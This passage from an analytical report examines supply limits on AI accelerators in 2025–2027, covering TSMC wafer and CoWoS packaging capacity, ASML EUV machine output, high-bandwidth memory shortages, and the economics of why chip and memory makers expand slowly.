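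Part of the extra output comes from converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, which leaves less capacity for older accelerators. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. One new 3 nm factory in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027, ahead of the one announced in October for 2028. Others should follow in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. That could free some 3 nm wafers as phone chip designers move to 2 nm, though AI chip designers will want 2 nm wafers too.

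These additions had not closed the gap between supply and demand by late 2026. In June Wei said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." In September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm and 2 nm capacity was still short. Nvidia and Apple held most of that capacity, while Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more at 3 nm. In October Wei said that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests even as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

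The evidence from Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into chips, is less clear. In September its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts, "We can ship significantly more" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He forecast less partly because supply was volatile and partly because he doubted that customers' data centers would be ready in time. In October he named capital as the biggest constraint on AI, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

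*Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), published by EconoTimes on 4 December, emphasizes wafers in its headline, but the limits it attributes to Broadcom itself are optical components and circuit boards. It forecasts that wafers and packaging will remain under pressure through 2027 and 2028, but cites no statement from Tan saying so. Broadcom evidently faced several shortages at once, and its statements do not single out wafers.

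### EUV machines, the limit behind the wafer limit

TSMC cannot equip a new factory until the tools for it have been built. EUV machines are the clearest example because only ASML makes them. Estimates of its yearly output include about 50 machines from TBPN Digest, 60 from Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*, and 70 from Kandek. The lower estimates may describe earlier years. According to the notes by 2ooks, output will rise to about 100 a year by 2030.

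The estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips comes from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, interviewed in March 2026 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dylan Patel*. As Kandek records it, Patel also estimated that the processor and memory wafers for one gigawatt need about 2 million EUV passes (each pass exposes one whole wafer once), enough to keep about 3.5 EUV machines busy for a year.

The breakdown is plausible. If a 3 nm wafer takes about 20 passes, the 55,000 wafers at 3 nm need 1.1 million passes. The 6,000 wafers at 5 nm need fewer than 100,000. That leaves roughly 800,000 passes for 170,000 memory wafers, or about five each. Memory makers therefore compete with TSMC for the same machines.

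The number of machines needed per gigawatt depends heavily on how fast each one works. Two million passes on 3.5 machines running continuously is an average of 65 wafers an hour. Live in the Future uses 230 wafers an hour, a speed at which one machine could do nearly all the work. It calculates that the world's roughly 280 machines could produce 30 million advanced wafers a year, about eight times what the industry made at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. Memory and other nodes account for only part of the difference. Machines also stop for maintenance, sit idle between wafers, and often need more light per exposure than the rated speed is based on. Patel's lower speed is more realistic, though a modest increase in it would noticeably reduce the number of machines needed.

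At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 70 new machines add enough capacity to make 20 gigawatts of accelerators a year. Total production can be higher because machines delivered in earlier years keep running. The roughly 300 already in use could support about 86 gigawatts a year if they made only accelerators. JPMorgan's forecast of 16.3 million accelerators for 2026 comes to around 16 gigawatts at 1,000 watts each, perhaps a fifth of what those 300 machines could support. As with wafers in 2025, AI could still grow by taking capacity from other uses.

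The limit becomes much stricter once most EUV machines are making AI chips. If ASML's output rises steadily from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030 and none are retired, the number in use will grow from about 300 to 725, or 19 percent a year. The computing power of accelerators sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Better chip designs can get more computing out of each wafer, and faster machines can expose more wafers, but both would have to improve extraordinarily fast to fill that gap. Patel's claim that EUV is the ultimate constraint is therefore well supported for later in the decade, but less so for 2026.

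Higher prices would not bring many more machines soon. AI companies could easily pay ASML more, since 3.5 machines at $300 to $350 million each cost little more than $1 billion, while renting a gigawatt of compute costs $10 to $13 billion a year, by the figures in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. But ASML depends on a few specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss for optics, and they would have to expand first. The next generation of EUV machines will not help soon either, because TSMC plans to use them in volume only from 2030, as Edelen (2026) reported in *TSMC to use ASML’s next-gen machines for high-volume chip manufacturing*.

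In 2026 the equipment shortage went beyond EUV. Wei said in June that TSMC was short of tools for advanced chips, and that the toolmakers blamed missing components from their own suppliers. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, he told customers that he had no more wafers to offer and jokingly suggested they ask three equipment companies for some, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). The three were ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. The last two make machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, so even a surplus of EUV machines would probably not have given TSMC all the wafers it wanted.

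## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

AI companies can get more processor wafers by taking them from phone makers, but they already buy nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. More packaging has to come from new capacity. More HBM can come from new capacity or from production lines that now make ordinary memory, which would leave less ordinary memory for other buyers.

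### How HBM is built

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Memory makers produce HBM dies in the same kind of factory as ordinary DRAM, but they also etch thousands of holes through the silicon, fill them with copper, and grind the wafer thinner than a human hair. They then stack 8 or 12 dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor, join the layers with solder bumps, and fill the gaps with resin. The copper carries data and power through the stack.

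Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 12 dies, with 3 gigabytes per die, so one accelerator needs 96 working memory dies. One bad joint can ruin a stack. If each layer bonds properly 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 89 percent of 12-layer stacks.

The stack's advantage is speed. The B300's memory, HBM3E, has 1,024 data lines per stack, and its successor, HBM4, has 2,048, while an ordinary DDR5 server module has 64. The B300 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its eight stacks, compared with about 0.6 for a server processor with 12 DDR5 modules.

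Memory bandwidth matters because an accelerator running a language model has to read the parameters the model uses from memory each time it generates a token. Reading 200 gigabytes takes 25 milliseconds from the B300's HBM and about a third of a second from the DDR5. One read can serve many users at once, but an accelerator with ordinary memory would still spend much of its time waiting for data.

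Designers can also put memory on the processor die itself, which makes it even faster but takes up a lot of expensive silicon. Groq uses this approach, and its first chip holds 230 megabytes, so matching the memory capacity of one B300 would take more than 1,200 of these chips.

### How CoWoS joins memory to the processor

Eight stacks of HBM4 need more than 16,000 data lines to the processor, and the wiring in a conventional package is too coarse to fit that many. *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) explains that longer wires would also add delay and use more power. The memory therefore has to sit within millimetres of the processor, on a base with much finer wiring.

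CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, thin pieces of silicon that contain wiring but no transistors. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks on this wafer, heats it to melt and join the solder bumps, and fills the gaps with resin. It then thins the wafer from the back to expose the vertical connections and cuts it into separate assemblies. Each assembly goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board with coarser wiring, which connects it to the server's circuit board.

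In newer versions, an organic layer replaces most of the silicon, and small silicon bridges provide the fine wiring only where dies meet. The research firm TrendForce expects this variant, CoWoS-L, to remain the mainstream choice for AI chips through 2028, according to a September 2026 notice on I-Connect007, an electronics trade site.

The materials in a package expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the package and crack its joints. 黃 describes tens of thousands of bumps going through three rounds of heating with almost no short circuits. TSMC's packaging yields are still above 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Improving them further can therefore add very little packaging capacity, whereas better yields can add more capacity for processor dies.

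Package size is a bigger problem. TSMC's largest packages in volume production cover about five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. 黃 uses a figure of 5.5 times, or about 4,700 square millimetres. If packages of that size are square, only about ten fit on a 300 mm wafer, and they cover two thirds of it. 黃 puts the usable share lower, at 45 percent. TSMC is also developing packages 14 times the area of one exposure, and a wafer would hold only two or three of those.

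### How much of the supply AI designers use

Epoch AI's study estimates how much of the world's 2025 supply of chip components went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It starts with the number of accelerators each company sold, inferred mostly from revenue and estimated selling prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it adjusts for changes in stocks of parts, unfinished chips and finished chips. It then multiplies the number of each chip by the wafers, packaging and memory that one chip needs, allowing for failures.

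Epoch AI then divided these totals by world supply, shifted back a few months to allow for production time. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated linearly between year-end figures from the industry sources SemiWiki and TrendForce, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for the period. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, which came to about $31.6 billion after the shift.

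Outsiders do not know most of these inputs exactly, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain one a triangular distribution, with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. It then drew a random value for each input, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times (10,000 in the data explorer that followed the study). The results are the median and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the calculated shares.

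The four designers used more than 90 percent of both CoWoS and HBM by value in 2025, compared with about 12 percent of leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI's later explorer puts their share of CoWoS at roughly 80 to 85 percent. Uncertainty in the inputs could explain the difference.

Some gaps in the study make AI's share look too small. The study leaves out any parts and unfinished chips that Google and Amazon had in stock, and it does not track designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. Other errors could make the share look too large or too small, because companies do not report sales of each accelerator and outsiders have to estimate the sizes and yields of many dies.

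A high share also doesn't prove a shortage, because AI companies could use 95 percent of an input that was easy to get if nobody else wanted it. The case that packaging and memory held back production depends on other evidence, such as suppliers selling out. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025).

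### Packaging first, then memory

Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, and the designers' share of output fell.

Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. The share jumped partly because Chinese buyers left the market, having stockpiled HBM in late 2024 before a US ban on sales to China took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. The Chinese buyers' departure raised the US designers' share without making memory scarcer, so the increase overstates how much the market tightened.

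Spending is better evidence that demand rose. The four designers' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, partly because newer chips carry more memory. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of shipped AI chips has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

Memory's share of component costs rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. Epoch AI's widest ranges for memory, 42 to 62 percent for the earlier quarter and 54 to 73 percent for the later one, overlap, but they assume that every cost estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction at once. An increase is therefore very likely, though its size is uncertain.

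If the four designers made most of the 10.1 million AI chips that JPMorgan counts for 2025, $52 billion is around $5,000 per chip, including about $3,000 for memory. Buyers of complete systems could absorb a large price rise, as they could with processor wafers.

### CoWoS capacity up to 2028

Reports from 2026 put TSMC's capacity at the end of the year at 120,000 wafers a month (黃) or 130,000 (AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report). Chen, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), relays market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 for 2028. With Epoch AI's figures for earlier years, the series looks like this:

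| Year | Wafers a month, at year-end where stated | Growth, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–130,000 | 1.8-fold |
| 2027 (market talk) | At least 200,000 | 1.6-fold |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

Capacity can grow this fast partly because packaging needs less demanding equipment than a leading-edge chip factory. In July, the wait for packaging tools was at least seven to nine months. TSMC still needs buildings for them, and the 13 factories it plans in Taiwan over the next few years include both packaging plants and chip factories.

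The number of accelerators is growing more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting larger. If the average package grew from three to five times the area of one exposure, each wafer would hold at least 40 percent fewer packages. An increase from 70,000 to 125,000 wafers would then produce only about 7 percent more packages, though each would contain more processors or memory.

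CoWoS capacity was still short in 2026. TSMC's Wei called it "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and Chen reported in September that it remained in short supply. Ordinary processors are also starting to compete for this capacity. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, because AI agents are raising demand for AMD's processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

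TSMC was considering raising its CoWoS packaging prices by up to 20 percent in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though the company had not confirmed this. Packaging is about 15 percent of component costs, so a 20 percent increase would add roughly $150 to the average accelerator. Hardly any AI buyer would cancel an order over that, so TSMC would still have to ration its capacity.

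### Memory sold out years ahead

In October 2025, SK Hynix expected memory supply to stay tight through 2027. A year later, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reported that the company expected the shortage to last through 2030. The company also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. That claim includes orders still under negotiation, since signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

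Samsung says it has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027 and keeps getting requests for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). It expects the memory market to stay tight in 2028.

Memory makers have an interest in claiming a shortage, because it can persuade customers to sign early, but their profits are hard to explain without one. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it sold its products, including ordinary memory, for about five times what they cost to make and sell.

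SK Hynix reported that customers were requesting more than twice the HBM it could supply. Real demand is probably lower, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to order more than they need. Some customers have begun redesigning their products to use less memory, which is better evidence of a shortage. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), they are moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks, and media reports name Nvidia as one of them. SK Hynix's management said the change was a way to get more stacks, and so build more accelerators, from a limited supply.

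An accelerator with eight 12-layer stacks needs 96 memory dies, while one with eight 8-layer stacks needs 64, so the same supply of dies is enough for 50 percent more accelerators. Each accelerator has less memory but can keep most of its bandwidth, because every stack still has its own data lines. If the 8-layer stacks use newer dies that hold 4 gigabytes instead of 3, memory per accelerator falls only from 288 to 256 gigabytes.

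So designers can loosen the memory limit somewhat, but only by making a new version of the product. Every extra accelerator also needs processor dies and a CoWoS package, so the full 50 percent would be available only if TSMC could supply both. Since buyers were giving up memory to build more chips, memory was probably a tighter limit than packaging in late 2026. But packaging was tight enough to become the main limit again if memory supply improved quickly.

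SK Hynix expects its new M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Its HBM4 yields were also ahead of plan, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). But the company had already agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its HBM customers, so new buyers may get little of the extra output.

### What HBM takes from ordinary memory

Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, so AI companies can still outbid the phone, PC and server makers that buy other memory. HBM supply is therefore more flexible than it appears from the four designers' share of over 90 percent.

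Moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM reduces total memory output, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up more of a wafer. HBM dies need room for the copper connections and the wide interface, and more of them fail during the extra manufacturing steps. In 2024 Micron said that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of gigabytes. At that ratio, a company that moves 10 percent of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM loses 10 percent of its memory output and gains back about 3.3 percent, so its total output falls by almost 7 percent.

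Switching a production line from ordinary memory to HBM pays only if HBM sells for at least three times as much per gigabyte, plus the cost of stacking. When ordinary memory becomes scarce and its price jumps, as it did in 2025, HBM buyers have to pay more to keep the same production lines. A shortage in either market therefore spreads to the other.

AI data centers also need ordinary memory for their servers. Server memory and HBM4 were among the main sources of SK Hynix's growth in the third quarter. If memory makers convert too many ordinary memory lines to HBM, a shortage of servers rather than HBM may delay the use of some accelerators.

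Each wafer converted to HBM will probably displace more ordinary memory in newer generations, because Samsung's next two, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and many more layers of metal wiring. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung sees this as an unavoidable limit on supply. The larger dies also offset part of the wafer area saved by using fewer dies in 8-layer stacks.

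### What Intel and other packaging companies can relieve

Intel's alternative to CoWoS, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges buried in the substrate under the edges where two dies meet. The bridges use far less silicon than an interposer, and because manufacturers make substrates on rectangular panels, large packages waste less space than on a round wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to HBM.

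Intel's EMIB would add to global packaging capacity because Intel runs its own plants. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is promoting EMIB-T for custom chips from Google and Amazon. 黃 is sceptical about alternatives to TSMC in general. He writes that Intel has limited capacity for Foveros, another of its packaging methods, and uses it mainly for its own products. He also writes that Samsung has less experience of volume production. By his estimate, testing a new package and moving volume production takes at least two to three years, so he thinks companies announce most switches to show that they are spreading their risk.

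On that schedule, a designer that began the move in 2026 would reach volume production in 2028 or 2029. Google and Amazon could benefit sooner if they started earlier. But a package from Intel needs just as much HBM as one from TSMC, so EMIB cannot increase the number of accelerators while memory supply is the limit.

Other companies can take over parts of the CoWoS process sooner. Interposers do not need a leading-edge node, so a foundry such as Taiwan's UMC can make them. Packaging specialists such as Amkor can mount finished assemblies on substrates and test them. Both companies are receiving overflow orders, and TSMC's packaging partners are expanding. But these suppliers have little spare capacity. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that outside packaging companies were raising prices as shortages spread to them.

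TSMC's own longer-term solution is CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. The first panels will measure 310 by 310 mm. Each has only about a third more area than a wafer but fits 16 square packages of 4,700 square millimetres, compared with about ten on a wafer. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC is speeding up this work, but 黃 does not expect the first version until 2028.

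### Substrates, circuit boards and lasers

Several cheaper parts were also in short supply in 2026. According to 张's transcript of TSMC's October call, an analyst listed ABF, an insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in a package's substrate, among the possible limits on AI chips. The analyst also described supply as fairly tight for networking lasers, which send data through optical fibre between racks. Broadcom was short of circuit boards and optical components.

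Substrates, boards and final assembly made up about 10 percent of component costs in late 2025, down from 15 percent in early 2024. Buyers can therefore pay suppliers generously to expand without adding much to the price of a chip. Larger packages need larger substrates, and Intel's EMIB process moves some of the most difficult wiring into the substrate, so wider use of EMIB could make the substrate shortage worse.

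A shortage of optical parts such as lasers can delay the clusters that connect thousands of accelerators, but it does not stop TSMC from finishing the accelerators themselves. There is much less public evidence on all these parts than on HBM and CoWoS, and none of it suggests that these parts limited total output for long.

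## Why the few suppliers add capacity slowly

By late 2026 TSMC was keeping about two thirds of its revenue after manufacturing costs, and SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue. Chip manufacturers are expanding, but more slowly than companies in many other industries would with such margins. They have to pay for a plant years before they know how much demand there will be for its chips, and an idle plant costs almost as much as a busy one.

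### What a new plant costs

In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would probably add four or more plants, including packaging plants, which works out at up to $25 billion each. According to The Star's *Exclusive-SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026), SK Hynix plans to spend 600 trillion won ($407 billion) on four plants in Yongin, near Seoul. That is about $100 billion per plant, but analysts expect the first to match the capacity of an existing complex with several factories.

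Wei told analysts in January that a new plant takes two to three years to build. He expected spending from the 2026 budget to add almost no output that year and a little in 2027, with most of the increase coming in 2028 and 2029. Reaching good yields can take another 12 to 18 months. Capacity also costs more with each generation. TSMC said the equipment and buildings for 1,000 wafers a month cost substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm.

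Most of these costs are fixed, so they stay the same however many wafers the plant makes. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, attributes nearly all of a foundry's costs to capital spending, which is somewhat too strong. TSMC invested $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, or $33 billion a year, and its manufacturing costs in 2025 were about $49 billion. Even if TSMC wrote off all its investment evenly over five years, the annual write-off would be about two thirds of those costs. But a foundry also has to pay its engineers and maintain its machines when orders fall, so Thompson's main point holds.

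Suppose a full plant has sales of 100 and costs of 40, of which 30 are fixed. If orders fall by half and prices hold, sales drop to 50 but costs only to 35, so profit falls from 60 to 15. TSMC's new plants have less profit to lose because the company is still depreciating their equipment. According to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that margins are generally very high once depreciation ends.

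### How much to build when demand is uncertain

A newspaper seller who buys papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one, has a small version of the same problem. Economists call the solution the newsvendor rule. Let u be the profit lost on each unit that customers want but the supplier cannot make, and o the loss on each unit of capacity that stands idle. If F is the chance that demand falls within capacity, one more unit of capacity gains u with probability 1 − F and loses o with probability F. The supplier should build until the two balance:

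u(1 − F) = oF, so F = u/(u + o)

Suppose a foundry loses u = 1.5 on each wafer it is short and o = 1 on each wafer of idle capacity. Its best target is u/(u + o) = 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, so it should build until it has a 60 percent chance of having enough capacity and accept a 40 percent chance of a shortage. Chip designers and cloud companies also lose profit on each missing wafer. If the whole chain loses u = 9 per missing wafer, and idle capacity still costs 1, the best target for the chain is 9/10, or 90 percent.

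These numbers are illustrative, but the foundry does get only a small share of an accelerator's value, since processor silicon makes up little more than 1 percent of the price of a complete system.

If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, the foundry will build 160 units of capacity, while the supply chain as a whole would do best with 190. On average, customers would use 7.5 of the extra 30 units and the other 22.5 would stand idle. The foundry would gain 11.25 from the extra sales and lose 22.5 on the idle capacity, so it would be 11.25 worse off. Its customers would gain 56.25, so both sides would benefit if the customers paid the foundry between 11.25 and 56.25 to build the extra capacity.

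This caution cannot explain the whole shortage. TSMC's supply to AI customers has been tight since 2024, and the company expects 2027 to be tighter than 2026. If each year independently had a 40 percent chance of a shortage, four in a row would happen less than 3 percent of the time. Consecutive shortages are more likely than that, because a plant not started in 2023 is missing in both 2026 and 2027. But TSMC probably also underestimated demand. It raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from close to 30 percent in January to slightly above 40 percent in July and 44 percent in October.

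TSMC has reason to discount its customers' forecasts. If three chip designers each plan to win half of the same market, their forecasts add up to 150 percent of it. Wei said in July, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore also talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers. According to 张's transcript of the October call, it sends its own teams to check construction and power supply at US data centers.

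The newsvendor rule treats missed sales as lost for good and idle capacity as wasted. But most of TSMC's customers have no alternative supplier, so an order it turns down this year may come back next year. That makes a shortage less costly to TSMC and gives it more reason to be cautious about expanding. Overbuilding is also less costly than the rule assumes, because growing demand may fill an idle plant a year or two later.

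### The value of waiting

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that waiting has value when an investment is hard to reverse and its returns are uncertain. A chipmaker may therefore sensibly delay building a plant even if it expects the plant to be profitable.

Suppose a plant costs $20 billion. It will be worth $36 billion if demand is strong and $10 billion if it is weak, with equal odds, and the company will learn which in a year. Building now has an expected profit of $3 billion. If the company waits, it builds only if demand is strong, so it has a 50 percent chance of making $16 billion. That chance is worth about $7.3 billion after discounting by 10 percent for the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $4.3 billion in lost sales, for instance because customers move to a rival.

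Companies can get some of this value by building in stages. TSMC bought a second large piece of land in Arizona before deciding everything it would build there. When analysts asked about the schedule for the new $100 billion, Wei said it would depend on the market. Land costs little compared with the equipment, which TSMC can order later, so buying the land early saves time without committing most of the money.

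Memory makers have more experience of demand falling short of expectations. Their products are fairly standardised, so a surplus at one company lowers the price for all of them. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (Park, 2026) describes a cycle in which makers expand during a boom and prices collapse two or three years later. This happened after the boom of 2018 and again when pandemic demand faded in 2022. SK Hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. Both had cut investment by then, just as demand for AI chips was starting to grow rapidly.

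Those losses help explain why makers were slow to build in 2023 and 2024, but they are a weaker reason for caution now. Money Today (2026) reported that SK Hynix had an operating margin of 76 percent on revenue of 79 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026. That is an operating profit of about 60 trillion won in three months, nearly eight times what the company lost in all of 2023. The next slump could be more expensive because the plants are now larger and cost more, but the company can also afford a much bigger loss.

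### Caution or market power

A supplier may also build too little, even without colluding with anyone, because scarcity keeps its prices high. Suppose three memory makers each sell 100 units at $5, and another 10 units would lower the price to $4.50. A maker that adds those units sells 110 for $495, less than the $500 it took in before, and also has to pay for the new plant. A newcomer with no existing sales would take in $45 from the same 10 units.

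Caution and market power both lead to too few plants and high profits, so neither fact shows which one is slowing expansion. Full factories show that suppliers are not holding back output from the plants they have, but a company with market power could still restrict supply by not building new ones.

TSMC's pricing is a better test of its motives. If it were limiting capacity to push prices up, it would presumably charge what the market would bear. But in July Wei ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold increases because, he said, customers could not survive them. Huang said in January that price rises over the previous few years had only covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. TSMC still benefits from tight capacity, and Huang credited part of its high profitability to full factories and its "disciplined approach to capacity planning". Its gross margin rose from 60 percent in 2025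 to 66 percent in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC may also be keeping prices moderate to discourage customers from helping a rival.

A company that profits from scarcity should also dislike new capacity elsewhere. Wei said he welcomed Intel's packaging technology because the packaging shortage was limiting his customers' growth. But this is little evidence of how TSMC views competing wafer capacity, since it sells more wafers when another company can package the chips. On wafers, Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. That intention is a reason to build more, and his statement shows that TSMC takes competition seriously.

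Memory makers look more like companies using market power, at least over prices. In August Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that the minimum prices in its new long-term contracts guarantee a gross margin far above the peak of any earlier cycle, as Park reported. A company that only wanted protection from losses would need a much lower minimum. Samsung, Hynix and others also pleaded guilty in the 2000s to fixing DRAM prices in the US. But a strong bargaining position in a shortage does not prove that memory makers caused it, and Micron, Samsung and Hynix are all building new plants.

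The most informative test of why suppliers add capacity slowly is whether they build more when customers guarantee to pay for idle capacity. A cautious supplier should build more, while one that wants to keep prices high may refuse the guarantee, or accept it and build no more than it had planned. Too little public information exists on how memory suppliers' plans changed after the contracts of 2026 to run this test for them. For TSMC, caution and low forecasts explain the evidence better than deliberate restriction does.

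### Does TSMC invest too little?

Thompson calls TSMC the brake on AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led the large cloud companies to spend far more, yet TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. He considers this rational for TSMC, which would have to pay for empty plants, but it shifts the risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips. Those losses are harder to see than an idle factory, and Thompson thinks they could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He argues that asking TSMC to build more will not help, and that only competition would make it take more risk.

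TSMC's budgets since then give this argument a partial test. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| Year | Capital spending | Sales | Spending as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36 | 76 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 30 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 41 | 122 | 34% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 60–64 | 176 | 35% |

The drop after 2022 supports Thompson's account of how the shortage began. His prediction that only competition would change TSMC's behaviour has been less accurate. When he wrote, TSMC's budget for 2026 was $52 billion to $56 billion. By July TSMC had raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion, about 50 percent more than it spent in 2025, although no rival had become a good substitute. Wei said the main reason was rising demand and the second was more expensive tools. The prospect of competition may have played a part, since he also said that TSMC considers competition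 in every business decision.

By October TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction, according to 张's transcript. It has 13 planned in Taiwan and will build another five or six abroad. In November its board approved another $40.9 billion for long-term capacity and related spending, TMTPost's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张* reported. That is as much as the company invested in all of 2025, though it may spread the money over several years.

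Relative to sales, however, TSMC is not taking noticeably more risk than in 2024. It has kept investment at about a third of sales, well below the share in 2022. It could afford to invest more, since its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 used less than half of its operating cash flow, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities. Focus Taiwan reported in October that TSMC had raised its sales forecast but left its investment budget unchanged.

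More money might not have bought much more capacity in 2026, because tools were short. In June Wei said that TSMC could not get enough equipment, and in July Huang said he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC had fitted its plans to the tools it expected to receive. By October management also acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. With a larger budget, TSMC would have driven up tool prices or taken machines from other chipmakers, at least until toolmakers expanded.

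Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for 2023 and 2024, when TSMC could have ordered more tools and chose not to. The 2027 budget will be a better test of whether TSMC is cautious now. In October, analysts expected that budget to be $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. If sales grow by 30 percent in 2027, TSMC would have to spend about $80 billion to keep investing the same share of its sales.

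### Contracts that move the risk to customers

The newsvendor example suggests a remedy, which is for customers to bear some of the cost of idle capacity. Memory makers widely adopted it in 2026. Their older long-term agreements gave them little protection. Mehrotra said that Micron's had lasted only 12 months and had not required customers to buy anything.

By the summer, Micron had signed 16 new contracts, most of which run until the end of 2030. The contracts are take-or-pay, which means customers commit to a volume and have to pay even if they do not take it. The contracts give customers no way to exit, and most let the price move only between a floor and a ceiling. Fourteen of them have a combined minimum value of about $100 billion. Customers have backed the contracts with $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash.

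Samsung uses five-year contracts that it and the customer extend by a year every year. Park writes that Samsung plans to put 60 to 70 percent of its memory capacity under long-term contracts and has signed its five largest data center customers. *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* (Wang, 2026) reports that the advance payments Samsung holds grew by 70 percent in the first half of 2026. SK Hynix has finished negotiations with more than ten customers and varies the price, deposit and structure for each. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) puts the share of capacity under long-term agreements at about 70 percent for Samsung and SK Hynix, 60 percent for Micron and 50 percent for the Japanese company Kioxia.

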